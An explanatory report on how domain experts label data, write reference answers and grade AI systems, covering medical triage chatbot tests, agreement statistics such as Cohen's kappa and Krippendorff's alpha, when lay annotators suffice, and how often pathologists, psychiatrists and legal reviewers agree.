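# Domain Experts as Annotators, Ground-Truth Providers and Evaluators of AI Systems

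## What do domain experts do for AI systems, and how is their reliability measured?

A domain expert, such as a physician or lawyer, is someone with professional training or long practice in the subject that an artificial intelligence (AI) system deals with. AI developers and researchers pay domain experts to label data, write test questions and answers, and grade what the systems produce. Lay annotators, who have no training in the subject, do some of the same work. When a company reports that its medical chatbot is right 80% of the time, it often means the chatbot matched the verdicts of a few physicians. Physicians disagree and make mistakes, so anyone who relies on the figure needs to know how reliable those verdicts were.

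### One chatbot answer and the experts behind it

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave invented patient cases to ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). In one case, a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The correct answer was D, but when given only the symptoms, the tool chose C, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, in 15 of 16 versions of the case. Across all the emergencies in the test, it chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), and 28 of those 33 were for the asthma case.

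Experts contributed to this result before the chatbot answered anything. Clinicians wrote the 60 cases. One of the researchers collected the relevant medical guidelines, and three physicians then labelled each case independently, using the guidelines and their own experience. Their labels became the ground truth, the answers treated as correct when scoring a system, whether or not they are in fact correct. Experts also label real cases. For *SAGE* (2026), a dataset of images from inside the digestive tract, medical experts marked which section of the gut each image showed and whether anything in it was abnormal.

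An answer in prose is harder to score than a letter from A to D, so experts write something to compare it with. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors draft ten medical scenarios and revise them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and those lists served as the reference answers. Another option is a rubric, which lists criteria for judging an answer, often with points attached. For the asthma patient, it might award points for sending him to hospital and deduct some for telling him not to worry. OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, HealthBench, uses rubrics, and physicians decide whether an answer meets a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed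 60,896 of these decisions and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Experts also check material that a machine has generated. They check ontologies too, which are formal lists of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the 60 triage cases again on six other models. A language model rewrote the cases in the words a patient would use, and a physician compared every rewrite with its source. The team dropped eight of the 60, including four that had softened the signs of urgency, which would have changed the right answer. Two automated graders, which are language models that score another system's answers, then turned the free-text advice into letters, and a physician labelled 24 of the answers without seeing the graders' decisions.

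Bean and colleagues tested what happens when people use the tool by giving their scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public, most of whom had a chatbot. On their own, the language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was advised to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. A doctor who had graded only the models' own answers to the full scenarios would have missed both problems. Professionals who use AI tools in their work can also evaluate them by reporting whether they helped.

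### Agreement, accuracy and validity

The three physicians who labelled the triage cases agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, and a score of 1 is perfect. It does not measure accuracy, which is whether the labels match the facts, or validity, which is whether the labels measure the thing that matters. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that statisticians often use "validity" for a rater's match with a gold standard, which this report calls accuracy.

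In eye screening, experts can look consistent and still often be wrong. Diabetic macular edema is a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy sight. A three-dimensional scan measures the swelling directly, but most screening programmes have only flat photographs, which graders check for hard exudates, deposits that often accompany the swelling. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, compared three retinal specialists' grades of about 1,000 photographs with the scans. The specialists identified 82% to 85% of the eyes with swelling. They correctly cleared only 45% to 50% of the eyes without it, and nearly two in three of their positive grades were wrong.

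The three specialists had almost the same error rates. This doesn't prove that they misjudged the same eyes, but they used the same kind of photograph and were trained to look for the same sign, hard exudates. That sign is unreliable, since only 42% of patients with hard exudates had the swelling in earlier work that Varadarajan and colleagues cite. So a fourth specialist would probably have made the same mistake. An algorithm trained on the scan results rather than on specialists' opinions of the photographs correctly cleared 80% of the healthy eyes and caught as many of the swollen ones as the specialists did.

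*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that annotators in education research can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception. For example, if their definition of an engaged pupil leaves out quiet ones, they can apply it consistently, and an AI system trained on their labels will consistently overlook quiet pupils. Measuring agreement between annotators would not reveal this error, because it lies in the definition of the label.

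The validity of the asthma result is also open to dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot answer with a single letter so that they could score it without ambiguity. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that this format contributed to the errors. On an asthma case of their own, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the original emergency cases, however, the six models did worse with free text, giving too low a level in 50% of responses, compared with 17% in the original format. All of the free-text failures were advice to see someone the same day, which the automated graders had scored as C.

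The measured failure rate tripled even though the physicians' labels did not change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their result does not show that the tool is reliable. But the figure "51.6% of emergencies" reflects both the tool and one way of questioning it, on four vignettes, and a worried patient would probably question it differently.

### Ground truth by outcome and by opinion

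In the eye study, a scan could show that the specialists were wrong. Often an outcome or an independent test can check experts' answers in this way, without relying on the opinion of whoever is grading. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists the usual checks for medical images: tissue under a microscope, follow-up examinations, a different type of scan, or what later happened to the patient. In other fields, the check can be an experiment or a mathematical proof.

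The triage labels have no such backing. The patients are fictional, so there are no outcomes to check, and D counts as correct only because three physicians judged it so after reading guidelines that one of them had compiled. They are very likely right about a case like the asthma patient, but other cases leave more room for doubt. When the physician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues reconsidered 15 disputed answers, the level this physician chose fell inside the official range in only six. The sample was small, deliberately difficult and judged by one person, so it gives no error rate for the labels. It does show that another physician can still disagree with the labels despite an agreement of 0.90 among the three co-authors. Because the ground truth is itself expert opinion, only more opinions can be used to resolve such disagreements.

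The two kinds are not always easy to separate. In the Thai hospital data that Varadarajan and colleagues used, an eye counted as swollen if the centre of the retina was at least 250 micrometres thick. That threshold is a convention, and doctors took the measurement by hand. Endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, is a harder case. Surgery, with or without examination of the tissue, has long been the standard for diagnosing it, but *The problem with the ‘truth’* describes known limitations in both. If developers have a radiologist label the scans instead, the model learns to reproduce that radiologist's opinion.

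### Putting numbers on agreement

Because so much ground truth rests on opinion, most studies report how well their experts agreed. The simplest figure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time. Two tossed coins match on half of all throws. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

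Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two physicians each grade the same 100 chatbot answers. They agree that 80 are correct and 5 are incorrect, so observed agreement is 85%. Of the other 15, the first physician alone accepts 8 and the second alone accepts 7. The first has therefore called 88 answers correct and the second 87. By chance, they would agree on "correct" in 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of cases and on "incorrect" in 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, for a total of 78.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

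If only the mix of answers changes, so that both physicians call 43 correct and 42 incorrect and split on 15 as before, agreement is still 85%. Chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The physicians now have far more bad answers on which to show that they can recognise one.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In *SAGE*, three experts who labelled the same 100 images reached an alpha of 0.53 for the section of the gut and 0.51 for anatomical landmarks.

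The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of variation in numerical scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored a language model's answers on mental health, and the ICC for a single expert was below 0.40 on every factor, which is conventionally considered poor. It was lowest, at 0.087, for how the answers handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Averaging the three experts' scores raised it to 0.223, because some of their individual differences cancel out. Alpha for the same factor was −0.203, which means the experts disagreed more than expected by chance.

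F1 comes from machine learning and treats one set of labels as the truth. For a given label, it combines precision (the share of items the grader flagged that deserved the label) with recall (the share of items deserving the label that the grader flagged). The formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels. In HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as automated grader had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. This score is not directly comparable with 85% agreement, as the two physicians in the first example above would score only 0.66 against each other.

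The table gives several statistics for the two versions of that example, including Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates.

| Statistic | 80 both correct, 5 both incorrect, 15 split | 43 both correct, 42 both incorrect, 15 split |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
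| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.40 | 0.85 |

### Comparing studies that report different statistics

In practice, experts can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews written by people and by AI systems. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 85.8% of 908 items, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked the tags that a language model had assigned to health queries. They agreed on 92% to 95% of the queries, but kappa was only between 0.00 and 0.18 because they found nearly every tag reasonable.

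The choice of statistic sometimes reverses which of two sets of ratings appears more reliable. Kim and colleagues also asked the scientists to rate how significant each criticism was on a three-level scale, and they agreed only 59.9% of the time. Kappa was 0.31, slightly higher than for correctness, but AC1 was 0.44, far lower than for correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, by Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), ten physicians graded the answers of five models. The physicians agreed more often about Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was nearly always wrong, than about the larger Gemma 3 27B (89.1% against 82.9%), but kappa was lower for the 4B model (0.618 against 0.656).

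Researchers differ on how to interpret a low kappa when percentage agreement is high. Kim and colleagues regard it as a known paradox of the statistic and rely mainly on AC1. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, are more reluctant to set kappa aside. In their data, two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided which dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues artificially balanced the numbers of accepted and rejected dogs but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. In the real data, however, the examiners agreed on only one of the eight dogs that either of them had rejected.

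That last count is a reason to keep considering kappa. If the purpose of grading is to catch dangerous answers, agreement on the 20 answers that at least one physician rejected in the worked example matters much more than agreement on the 80 good ones that both approved. Both physicians rejected only 5 of those 20, which kappa and the F1 for "incorrect" reflect but percent agreement and AC1 do not. But a kappa that depends on so few items is imprecise. For the dogs, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

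If one study reports 85% agreement and another a kappa of 0.31, the first didn't necessarily have better experts, because the same set of labels can produce both figures. Even two kappas can't be safely compared unless the mix of labels was similar. The full table of counts lets a reader calculate both measures. For two raters and two labels, the percent agreement and how often each rater used each label are enough to calculate kappa with the formula above. The verbal grades that often accompany the numbers are less useful. On the scale that Kim and colleagues adopted, agreement on the same 908 pairs of judgements is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

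The term ICC can refer to two different quantities. Borgohain and Mariathas report a physician ICC of 2.4% for HealthBench, which in their analysis is the share of variation in verdicts that comes from some physicians being consistently stricter than others. A low value is therefore good, although 2.4% would be very poor if the ICC were a measure of reliability.

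## Which judgements need an expert?

Domain experts are scarce, so researchers have long studied which labels untrained people can supply. Anyone who reads German can tell whether a German restaurant review praises the food, but deciding whether a wheezing patient should go to hospital takes medical knowledge. Many labelling tasks fall between these two, and whether a lay annotator can do the job depends on a few features of the task.

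Whether a judgement needs an expert depends partly on whether the necessary knowledge fits into written guidelines. A page of rules can explain how to mark drug names in a sentence, but not how to read a scan as a radiologist would. When the guidelines don't cover a case, a lay annotator may be able to look the answer up, if someone has published it in a form that a non-specialist can follow. It also helps if a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. Someone who can't write a program can still run one and see whether it works, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look as convincing as a right one to anybody without medical training.

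Lay annotators will still make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether they make the same ones. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote of five is then right 84% of the time, and a vote of fifteen 95%. But if a question misleads 70% of lay people in the same way, a vote of fifteen is wrong 95% of the time, because voting amplifies whatever most of the annotators believe. Averaging numerical scores has the same limitation. If annotators share a bias b, and their individual errors around it are independent with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of n scores is

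b² + σ²/n

Adding annotators shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

### Where lay annotators were enough

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid lay annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one, they rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions. Six experts had rated the same headlines. Across the six emotions, a single expert's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of five experts, and a single lay annotator's had a correlation of 0.42.

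Lay annotators could match one expert when their scores were averaged. This took four lay annotators on average, but the number varied by emotion: two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten lay annotators fell slightly short of one expert (0.69 against 0.71).

Correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If every lay annotator had rated every headline 20 points too high for anger, the correlation with the experts would have stayed the same. So the experiment shows that averaging removes random errors, but it could not have detected a shared tendency to rate high. Snow and colleagues also chose tasks they expected lay people to be able to learn, and simplified one by reducing fourteen possible relations between two events to "before" and "after".

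On tasks like these, lay annotators can correct experts. Ten of them voted on which of three meanings the word "president" had in each of 177 passages, and the vote differed from the expert label only once. In that passage, the expert had mislabelled the president of Egypt as the president of a company.

In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) studied a task that seems to need medical knowledge. Annotators read sentences from medical abstracts and decided whether each expressed a particular relation between two terms, such as a drug treating a disease. The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken the US licensing exam. One student and 15 lay annotators labelled each of the 975 sentences.

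The lay annotators could tick several relations from a list, and Dumitrache and colleagues kept their disagreements instead of taking a simple majority. They scored each relation in a sentence by dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. In one sentence, "diagnoses" got 7 votes, "treats" and "associated with" got 3 each, and two other options got 1 each, so "diagnoses" scored 7/√69, or 0.84, and "treats" scored 0.36. They counted a relation as present if its score passed a threshold.

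By this method, the lay labels had an F1 of 0.91 for "causes" and 0.97 for "treats", compared with 0.84 and 0.91 for the medical students. Only the difference for "treats" was statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favoured the lay annotators, since it set fifteen of them against one student and used the threshold at which their labels best matched the students'. The research team also settled the disputed sentences itself. A single lay annotator was a poor substitute. A program trained on single lay labels reached an F1 of only 0.48 for "causes", compared with 0.64 with labels from either the students or the whole lay group.

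Medical knowledge caused some of the students' errors. One sentence said that somebody was the first to describe the relation between haemophilia and a joint disease. Students marked it as saying that haemophilia causes the disease, which is medically true but isn't in the sentence. Lay annotators made a different mistake. When a sentence mentioned antivirals and antibiotics as treatments for influenza, some of them marked "treats" as the relation between antivirals and antibiotics. Combining the answers of fifteen lay annotators removed many such errors, because they rarely all made the same one, but each sentence had only one student, whose errors went uncorrected. Dumitrache and colleagues therefore recommend using several experts per sentence. In their earlier test on 90 sentences, two experts had agreed on the correct relation only 30% of the time.

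The lay annotators did well here because they could answer from the wording of the sentence in front of them, without knowing whether the drug works. Crowds have also had some success at checking relations in medical ontologies, where the answer is not in the text they are shown.

### Questions that a web search does not settle

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is at the other extreme. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% not counting mistakes they later recognised. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes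 per question.

With four options, guessing gives 25% on average. If everyone who doesn't know an answer picks at random, the non-specialists' score of 34% means they knew the answer to about 12% of the questions, and the specialists' 65% means they knew about 53%. The non-specialists also only had to recognise the right answer among the options. For questions like these, neither searching nor a list of options makes up for training in the field. The gap would be smaller on ordinary science questions, because GPQA's questions were written to be hard to answer by searching.

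AI models have since passed both groups. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that in September 2024, o1 became the first model to beat PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has the top score, 96.3%, in the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its own ranking, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), because the best ones all score around 95%.

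The exact margin over people is uncertain. Artificial Analysis gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* attributes them to the full set. Diamond contains only questions that both specialist checkers got right and most non-specialists got wrong, so human scores on it would differ from those on the full set. OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting experts to answer the Diamond questions.

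### Knowing the subject and knowing the labelling scheme

Some annotators are experts only in the labelling scheme. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews: lay annotators from an online platform, students from computer science and related courses, a language model (Google's Gemma 3 27B) and one expert. The expert was a doctoral student who had experience of this kind of labelling but did not specialise in restaurants.

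In the easier task, annotators chose what a sentence was about from five categories, such as food, service and price, and labelled the opinion as positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the opinion's target. Donhauser and colleagues then trained or prompted several models with each set of labels and tested them on 924 further sentences, which two experienced annotators had labelled.

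On the easier task, the source of the labels hardly mattered. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, had an F1 between 0.85 and 0.86 with all four sets of labels. On the harder task, it scored 0.65 with the lay labels, 0.66 with Gemma's, 0.69 with the students' and 0.71 with the expert's. The lay labels gave the worst result for every model on this task, and the expert's gave the best for three of the four models.

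The lay annotators understood the reviews, but they marked too many words or split one phrase into pieces because they had not absorbed rules such as marking only the first mention of a target. Even the two experienced annotators improved with practice, presumably without learning anything more about restaurants. On the harder task, their agreement, also measured by F1, was 0.63 in the first batch of test sentences and 0.77 in the last, after they had discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

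Two students misread the guidelines and labelled every category that a sentence didn't mention as neutral. Agreement among the students dropped to about 0.5 in two of the five batches, but the models trained on their labels did about as well as the other models. Three students labelled each sentence and the majority decided, so the other two could probably outvote the one who had misunderstood.

The expert's advantage on the harder task is less certain than it appears from the scores. Donhauser and colleagues used only one expert, so they could not measure how far another would have agreed. The expert had also helped to curate the existing labels they started from, and accepted 1,333 of them, revised 92 and removed 10. People with similar experience to the expert labelled the test sentences, so some of the advantage may come from shared conventions.

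### Errors that lay annotators share

When judging empathy, lay annotators make errors that averaging does not remove. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, lay annotators and three language models rated the replies on 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unwanted advice. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily and, unlike correlation, falls when one group rates everything higher.

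Median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between lay annotators and experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main comparison, reached 0.60 with the experts. Lay annotators gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a supporter dismissive, at least one lay annotator saw validation or understanding. Two experts never contradicted each other in this way. In one of these conversations, the supporter replied that we all wish things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone.

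Lay annotators agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other, even when the lay ratings were averaged or the annotators had an hour of training. Trained lay annotators reached a kappa of 0.51 with the experts on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, a fairly concrete question, while pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay annotators give credit for good intentions. They also suggest that people who don't write very empathic messages may fail to recognise them, but they did not test this.

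Whether the experts were right depends on what the ratings are for. In one of the four sets of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of nine qualities, the lay annotators agreed with these ratings more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. A developer who wants to know whether users feel understood might therefore prefer lay ratings or, better still, ask the users. Kumar and colleagues are more cautious, since the lay annotators and the people who asked for support may both have rated generously out of politeness. Experts are the better choice for judging a reply against a theory of good support, which their training covers.

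### Categories that nobody applies consistently

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) found a task on which neither people nor models were reliable. They trained 24 linguistics students for a semester to label sentences from TED talks. Two students read each talk and decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged someone's character or behaviour, or assessed a thing. Agreement between the students (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.38 for the first decision and only 0.19 to 0.23 for the three categories.

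A speaker in one talk says "it's been a weird 100 years". One student read this as an assessment of a thing and the other as a judgement of behaviour. Both readings are defensible, because the sentence is literally about the years but can imply criticism of the people who lived in them. The guidelines did not specify whether to label the literal or the implied meaning.

A senior linguist labelled 440 sentences as ground truth, and three language models agreed with the linguist at an alpha of 0.23 to 0.47. On the three categories, the models' agreement figures were higher than the students'. But the student figures measure agreement among two students and the linguist, so they also include the students' disagreements with each other. Further training raised one model's F1 for spotting evaluative sentences to 0.77 but made it worse at telling the categories apart. Imamovic and colleagues conclude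 that neither the students' labels nor the models' are reliable enough to train other systems on.

Hiring additional senior linguists might not help much. Imamovic and colleagues had only one, so nobody knows whether a second would have chosen the same labels. In an earlier study of book reviews, which they cite, two annotators discussed their disagreements halfway through and still reached an average F1 of only 0.52 to 0.59 on the same three categories. Improving the annotation scheme first would make more sense, for instance by having annotators mark the words that led them to each label, as Imamovic and colleagues suggest.

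The table matches types of task with the label source that these results support.

| Type of task | Suitable source of labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday language with few options, such as the emotion in a headline | Several lay annotators, with their scores averaged or put to a vote | Four matched one expert on average, but ten did not for fear (Snow and colleagues) |
| The relation that a technical sentence expresses | Ten or more lay annotators per sentence, or several experts | F1 of 0.91 and 0.97 for 15 lay annotators, 0.84 and 0.91 for one medical student (Dumitrache and colleagues) |
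| Specialist science questions that a web search does not settle | Specialists in the same field | 65% correct for specialists, 34% for skilled people from other fields (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*) |
| Broad categories with simple rules, such as the topic and tone of a review | Lay annotators, students or a language model | F1 of about 0.85 to 0.86 for one model with any source of labels (Donhauser and colleagues) |
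| Exact phrases under detailed rules | People with practice in the labelling scheme | F1 of 0.71 for the same model with one expert's labels, 0.65 with lay labels (Donhauser and colleagues) |
| Quality by the standards of a professional theory, such as empathic support | Trained experts; the recipients themselves if the question is how they felt | Median kappa of 0.58 between experts, 0.33 between lay annotators and experts (Kumar and colleagues) |
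| Categories with unclear boundaries | None until the guidelines are clearer | Alpha of 0.19 to 0.23 between trained students, 0.23 to 0.47 between models and a linguist (Imamovic and colleagues) |

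## How often do experts agree when they classify the same case?

Developers of diagnostic and legal AI take many of their labels from experts' everyday work, such as a pathologist's reading of a biopsy or a lawyer's decision that an email is relevant to a lawsuit. Even after years of using the same categories, two experts may classify the same case differently, and the likelihood of this varies greatly from case to case.

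### Breast biopsies

Pathologists classify breast biopsies on a scale from benign tissue to invasive cancer. Between these are atypia, an abnormal growth of cells that raises the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 practising pathologists from eight US states to sort biopsies into these four categories. Each pathologist read 60 of the 240 slides, which each came from a different patient.

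Three internationally recognised specialists provided the reference diagnoses. They first read all 240 slides independently, without knowing the original diagnoses, and all three agreed on 180. They settled the rest in meetings. According to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, they looked at the disputed slides again through a shared microscope and discussed them until all three accepted one diagnosis for each.

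The practising pathologists gave the same diagnosis as the panel in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. The table compares their diagnoses with the panel members' own first diagnoses, made before any discussion.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Agreement of practising pathologists | Agreement of panel members' first diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
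| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All slides | 75% | 90% |

The panel members' figures are somewhat inflated, since each member helped decide the final diagnosis, but they too had the most trouble with atypia. In their readings of atypia cases, the practising pathologists chose a less serious category than the final diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time. Elmore and her co-authors later described such growths as a grey area with "subjective boundaries imposed on a biological continuum" (quoted in The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*). Two pathologists can classify the same cells differently, and the researchers had given the pathologists no standard definitions.

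The panel's diagnoses weren't necessarily correct. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that they predict patients' outcomes better than the practising pathologists' diagnoses do. On 17 slides where the panel members initially disagreed, their final diagnosis differed from the one most practising pathologists chose. Using the majority's diagnosis for those slides barely changed the overall result. The 75% is therefore a fairly stable measure of agreement, but it doesn't show how often either group was right.

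Agreement also depends on the choice of slides. Atypia and DCIS made up 60% of the test, whereas only 4% to 10% of real biopsies show atypia. *Variability in Pathologists' Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides* combines the same readings with how often each diagnosis occurs among US women aged 50 to 59, and estimates that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses.

However, the panel would confirm only 38% of atypia diagnoses and would downgrade 54% to benign. The 38% is lower than the 48% in the table because most real biopsies are benign, so even a small share of benign slides misread as atypia can outnumber the true cases. For anyone training a model on atypia labels from hospital records, the 38% matters more than the 92.3%. Labels in real records are probably more accurate than this estimate suggests, because pathologists in practice can look at several slides, order special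 stains and consult a colleague.

### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists rely largely on what patients tell them. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how well clinicians agreed when they used draft criteria for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, without knowing any previous diagnosis. The two interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

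For major depression, one of the most familiar psychiatric diagnoses, kappa was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. Clinicians agreed much better on post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67) and on major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia (0.78). For mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a precise estimate, 14 had a kappa of at least 0.40.

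To see what 0.28 means for a patient, suppose that clinicians give the diagnosis to a share p of all patients. The chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis is then

p + κ(1 − p)

At the four sites, between 19% and 37% of patients met the DSM-5 criteria for major depression. If the rate is 30% and kappa is 0.28, a second clinician would confirm a first clinician's diagnosis of depression about 50% of the time (0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70). The two clinicians would still agree on about 70% of all patients, mostly because they would agree on who is not depressed.

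Some of this disagreement comes from the patients rather than the clinicians' judgement. A patient may describe their symptoms differently in the second interview, or feel better by then. In trials for the previous edition, two clinicians often watched the same videotaped interview, which removes this source of disagreement. The DSM-5 researchers also accepted patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, and expected lower agreement as a result. Their approach is closer to the ordinary practice that produces the labels in patients' records.

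Critics thought the researchers were too generous in calling a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good". The letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* objects that other researchers, studying children's skin lesions, had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

### Relevance in legal documents

In US lawsuits, each side must give the other any documents it requests that may be relevant to the case. Lawyers or other reviewers have traditionally found these by reading documents one by one. In *Document categorization in legal electronic discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two new teams from a legal review company relabel a random sample of 5,000 documents from one such review. In the original review, 225 attorneys had labelled documents from the merger of two telecommunications companies, Verizon and MCI, for the US Department of Justice.

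The new teams disagreed with each other on 1,487 documents, so they agreed on 70%. Most of the documents they agreed on were irrelevant, so researchers in this field often report overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers marked as relevant divided by the number at least one marked as relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated an overlap of 28.1% between the two teams and about 16% between either team and the original attorneys.

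The overlap was only 16% partly because the new teams applied a much broader idea of relevance. Grossman and Cormack's figures imply that the original attorneys marked about 490 of the 5,000 documents as relevant, while the new teams marked about 1,220 and 1,430. Even if the first new team had marked every document the attorneys did, the overlap would have been only 40%.

A senior Verizon lawyer then settled the disagreements between the new teams. The same work by the first team had an F1 of 0.68 when measured against the resulting labels, but 0.28 when measured against the original attorneys' decisions. The 0.68 is too favourable because any label that both teams had chosen counted as correct.

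Roitblat and colleagues also tested two computer systems on these documents. The systems had F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.38 against the original decisions, compared with 0.28 and 0.27 for the human teams. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the machines were no less accurate than people. Grossman and Cormack found the comparison inconclusive, because the choice of reference affected the scores far more than the choice between people and machines.

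Grossman and Cormack found stronger evidence in a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents that matched invented legal requests. Two of the teams used software to pick out likely documents, and people read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Law students or professional reviewers labelled samples by hand, and a senior lawyer ruled on any labels that a participating team disputed. Across five requests, the software-assisted teams had an average F1 of 0.80, compared with an estimated 0.36 for reading everything by hand. Most of the difference was in precision (85% against 32%). The difference in recall (77% against 59%) was not statistically significant.

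This comparison favours the software. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams because they expected those teams to do well, and Cormack had helped to run one of them. On a request about football and gambling, the manual reviewers did as well as the software. But the results still show that having a lawyer read every document is not a safe way to define ground truth.

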